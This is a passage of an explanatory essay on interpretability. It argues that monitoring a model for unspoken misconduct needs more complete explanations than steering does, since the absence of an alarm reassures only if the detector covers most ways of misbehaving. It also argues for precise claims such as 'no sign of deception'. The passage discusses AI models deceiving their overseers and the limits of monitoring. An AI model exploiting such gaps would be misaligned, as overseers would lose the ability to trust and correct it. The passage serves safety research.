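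Monitoring a model for misconduct it does not write about also requires a more complete explanation than steering does. An alarm is useful even if nobody fully understands the detector, because people can investigate what triggered it. But the absence of an alarm is reassuring only if the detector would respond to most of the ways the model could misbehave. Anthropic's team has postponed the goal of full understanding, but because this monitoring is one of its main practical projects, the team will still have to ask what its tools miss.

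### What an unreachable ideal is good for

A complete explanation can serve as a standard even if nobody produces one. Researchers can't clearly define an explanation's error until they say what it was supposed to cover. For example, they can tell that a dictionary of features misses something only because they can compare it with the full activations.

Researchers can also use the ideal to rank some partial explanations. One explanation is better than another if it explains everything the other does and more, at the same tolerance. When two explanations cover different things, researchers can't choose between them on completeness alone. For example, a safety team might need an explanation of one rare, dangerous behaviour far more than an explanation of nearly all the model's ordinary answers.

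The ideal may be most useful in practice for making claims more precise. "We found no sign of deception" could mean that researchers examined a whole model or that they tried one detector on a thousand prompts. A useful report would state the inputs, the permitted error, which parts of the model the researchers examined, and what they could not explain. Readers could then judge whether the evidence supports a claim about one behaviour or about the whole model.

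The ideal misdirects effort when researchers pursue a measure of completeness without asking what it is for. Google DeepMind's team thinks it made this mistake with reconstruction error in 2024. The ideal can also draw researchers to small networks simply because they are easier to explain completely. The team does not rule out such projects, but it asks for a more convincing reason to expect the results to matter for advanced models. Rejecting the steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 because nobody could explain the whole model would also be a mistake, since the alternative was to trust a misleading 0% result.

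The ideal should therefore influence what researchers claim more than which projects they choose. The exception is work meant to rule out a whole kind of mechanism, which requires completeness even when researchers can already steer the model or find bugs. Nanda does not expect interpretability to make AI safe by itself, and developers who cannot yet rule out a dangerous mechanism will need other safeguards against it.
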